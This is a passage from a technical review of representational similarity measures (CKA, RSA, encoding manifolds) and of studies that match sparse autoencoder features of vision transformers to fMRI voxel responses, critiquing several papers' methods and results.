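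Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of activations, $X$ and $Y$, after subtracting each unit's mean:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator sums the squared covariances between every unit in one system and every unit in the other, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1.

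| Comparison | After reordering the units | After a rotation | After any invertible linear change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares | Same | Same | Same |
| Ridge regression | Same | Same | Can change |
| RSA with ordinary distances | Same | Same | Can change |
| CKA | Same | Same | Can change |
| One-to-one matching | Same | Can change | Can change |

(Some RSA studies define distance as one minus the correlation across units. This subtracts the mean over units, so strictly it is unaffected only by rotations that leave the all-ones direction fixed.)

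The number of units can still affect CKA. Bertram and colleagues note that it has a known bias towards its maximum when there are few stimuli and many units. For two networks whose $d$ units are all independent noise, CKA over $n$ images is about $d/(d+n)$. With 1,000 images, that is 0.43 for 768 channels and 0.99 for 151,296 token-by-channel entries. Real activations are more correlated than noise, which reduces the bias. Shuffling the order of one system's images is an easy way to check for it.

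Superposition can push scores the other way. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) consider two networks that compress the same $n$ independent features into $m$ units, each with its own random projection. When $m$ is much smaller than $n$, both RSA and CKA are about $m/n$. With 7,680 features in 768 channels, the networks would score only about 0.1 despite having identical features. Linear regression scores also fall, because linear regression can't undo the compression. In simulations, pairs of networks that shared only some of their features could score higher than more heavily compressed pairs that shared all of them.

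Real networks trained on similar images probably don't learn independent projections, so 0.1 is closer to a worst case. Liu and colleagues also tested pairs of DINO and CLIP models. In most cases, one model's SAE features predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. However, they trained the two SAEs jointly, with an objective that included reconstructing each model's activations from the other's features, so some of the advantage may come from that training.

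### Encoding manifolds

RSA treats each stimulus as a point whose coordinates are the neurons' responses. An *encoding manifold* instead treats each neuron as a point, placed according to its responses to all the stimuli, so neurons with similar tuning lie close together. To build one, Bertram and colleagues break the responses down into a few non-negative patterns, link neurons that use similar patterns, and lay out the resulting graph in a few dimensions. Neurons from the mouse retina form separate clusters that match known cell types, while neurons from V1 form a continuum.

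To compare two encoding manifolds, they use the Gromov–Wasserstein distance:

$$\mathrm{GW}=\sqrt{\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,i',j,j'}\big(C_{ii'}-D_{jj'}\big)^2\,\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{i'j'}}$$

$C$ contains the distances between neurons in the first population, $D$ contains those in the second, and $\pi_{ij}$ is how strongly neuron $i$ in the first is paired with neuron $j$ in the second. Minimizing over $\pi$ pairs neurons so that those close together in one population are also close together in the other. The resulting distance is then converted into a similarity score, which is 1 for manifolds of the same shape.

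They tested the measure on the digit-recognition networks from the orientation section, in which an extra training term made neurons with the same preferred digit respond alike. The scores below, averaged over 20 random seeds, compare each kind of network with ordinary networks.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with the extra term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
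| Encoding manifold similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

With the extra term, the sets of neurons that contributed to different digits also overlapped less (0.407 compared with 0.463). RSA can partly detect such changes. When the extra term had five times the weight, the RSA score fell to 0.897, while manifold similarity fell to 0.284.

The contrast fits the table of invariances. Rotating a population leaves RSA and CKA unchanged but gives every neuron a new tuning curve, so it can completely rearrange the encoding manifold. The digit networks have fixed axes, but the encoding manifold of a ViT's residual stream partly reflects the choice of coordinates.

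### The encoding manifold of a ViT

For ViT-B/16, Bertram and colleagues used the 2,000 highly active token-by-channel entries described in the orientation section. They drew two kinds of sample from these, each with about 100 entries. One was spread across the manifold, and the other consisted of ten tight groups.

Both samples closely resembled the full set. RSA was 0.94 for the spread sample and 0.98 for the clustered one, and CKA was 0.85 and 0.96, respectively. Bertram and colleagues call the two samples indistinguishable, though the clustered sample has the higher average on both measures. They reasonably draw no conclusions from this about the structure of the ViT's manifold.

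The sample may contain very few different channels. If a channel is large at every token, all 197 of its entries can pass the selection, and ten such channels would nearly fill the sample of 2,000. The copies of each channel could then form clusters in the manifold that result from the selection rule. Copies of the same filter could also end up far apart, because two patches may give the same response at different times as a pattern moves across the image.

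Massive activations can also make other entries nearly constant. Before the analysis, the researchers make all responses non-negative by subtracting the lowest value in the whole table. If one selected entry reaches −200, an entry that varied between −1 and 1 now varies between 199 and 201. A later step divides each entry by its maximum, so this entry then varies only between about 0.99 and 1.

Anyone drawing conclusions about a ViT from its encoding manifold could sample entries at random, leave out high-norm tokens, and repeat the analysis after rotating the channels. MLP neurons would be a better starting point because GELU fixes their axes.

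### Matching SAE features to brain responses

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, looked for the SAE feature that best matches each small piece of human visual cortex. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people viewed up to 10,000 photographs each during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. The voxels came from nine regions, from V1 to areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies, scenes, words or food.

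They trained a separate SAE on each layer of five ViTs and one ResNet50, with 16 times as many features as activations. For each voxel, they chose the feature whose responses had the highest cosine similarity to the voxel's. They standardised both sets of responses first, so the cosine similarity equals their correlation across images. They also trained a linear encoding model for comparison. The scores are averages over voxels and people.

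| Model | Best SAE feature | Linear encoding model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.233 | 0.275 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 0.207 | 0.259 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.225 | 0.223 |
| DINOv2 | 0.216 | 0.264 |
| SAM (a segmentation model) | 0.198 | 0.242 |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 0.231 | 0.190 |

A correlation of 0.233 means the feature shares about 5% of the voxel's variance. Some of the remaining variance is measurement noise, and the scores are not corrected for it. The paper emphasises a maximum of 0.76 for a single voxel, but this is hard to reconcile with its results for that person, where no individual model exceeds 0.644.

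Mao and colleagues chose the best feature on the same images they used to score it, which inflates the result. The effect is probably small, because with 9,000 images, the best of the roughly 147,000 features in a 12-layer ViT would reach a correlation of only about 0.05 if all of them were independent of the voxel.

More importantly, Mao and colleagues report no scores for random directions, raw channels or an untrained SAE, so their table doesn't show that training the SAE improved the matches. They left out the SAE's ReLU when computing the similarities, so each "feature" is just a direction in the ViT's activations. The linear encoding model can use any of these directions, which suggests it was poorly fitted wherever a single feature beat it. Thousands of random directions per layer would also include some that correlate with a given voxel.

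The images that activate the matched features are better evidence. In CLIP's last layer, the features that best matched the brain areas for faces, bodies, scenes, words and food responded most to pictures of those things. But in the last layers of the masked autoencoder and SAM, the features matched to the body, scene and word areas seemed to respond to simpler visual properties.

Early layers tended to match early visual areas, and later layers higher ones, which agrees with results from other methods. The features came from the class token in every model except SAM, where the researchers averaged over patches. Neither choice preserves location, but a voxel in V1 responds to one small part of the visual field. A poor match in V1 could therefore reflect the pooling rather than the ViT.

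Longon and colleagues compared SAE features with raw activations. They used ridge regression to predict the responses of 7,000 to 9,000 voxels per person in the higher visual areas of four people from the same dataset. For the person whose results they report in detail, replacing the raw activations with SAE features improved the prediction by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the class token of ViT-B/16. The other three showed similar patterns. Their method includes SAEs with random weights to control for the larger number of features.

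An invertible linear change can't improve a least-squares prediction, so this gain must come from something else, most likely the SAE's nonlinear selection step. The ridge penalty could also contribute, because it depends on how the SAE scales its features. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE may be constructing new representations instead of separating superposed ones. Either way, the 3.5% gain is modest, and it supports the SAE's features as a set without showing that any one of them corresponds to a cell.

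### What a voxel averages

The voxels in the Natural Scenes Dataset are 1.8 millimetres wide and contain many thousands of neurons. The scanner's grid sets their borders, so moving the grid by half a voxel would produce a different set of units. A voxel is therefore more like a direction in activation space than a recorded neuron, because it is a weighted combination of cells, though only of neighbouring ones.

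Averaging over the cells in a voxel can hide their tuning. The average of the two orientation-selective units A and B from the previous section is 0.5 at every angle, so a voxel that contained equal numbers of both would have a flat tuning curve. Averaging hides less where neighbouring cells have similar preferences, as in the face area.

If a linear encoding model predicts every cell in a voxel from weighted sums of a ViT's activations, the average of those sums predicts the voxel. But a model can also predict the average while getting the individual cells wrong.

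One-to-one matching between ViT units and voxels favours units that resemble what neighbouring cells have in common. Suppose a voxel averages 100 cells, and any two of them correlate at 0.2 because they share a common signal. A ViT unit identical to one of the cells would correlate with the voxel at only 0.46, while a unit that followed only the common signal would reach 0.98. A unit that matches a face-selective voxel therefore need not resemble any single neuron in it.

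Researchers can also try to separate the mixture in the brain recordings. *BrainExplore* (2025) trained an SAE on the fMRI responses themselves, which breaks each person's activity into a set of spatial patterns. It had only about 10,000 measured responses, so it added about 120,000 that an encoding model had predicted from images. The patterns may therefore partly reflect the encoding model. Each is also still a pattern over voxels, so the SAE can't recover differences between cells that the scanner has averaged away.
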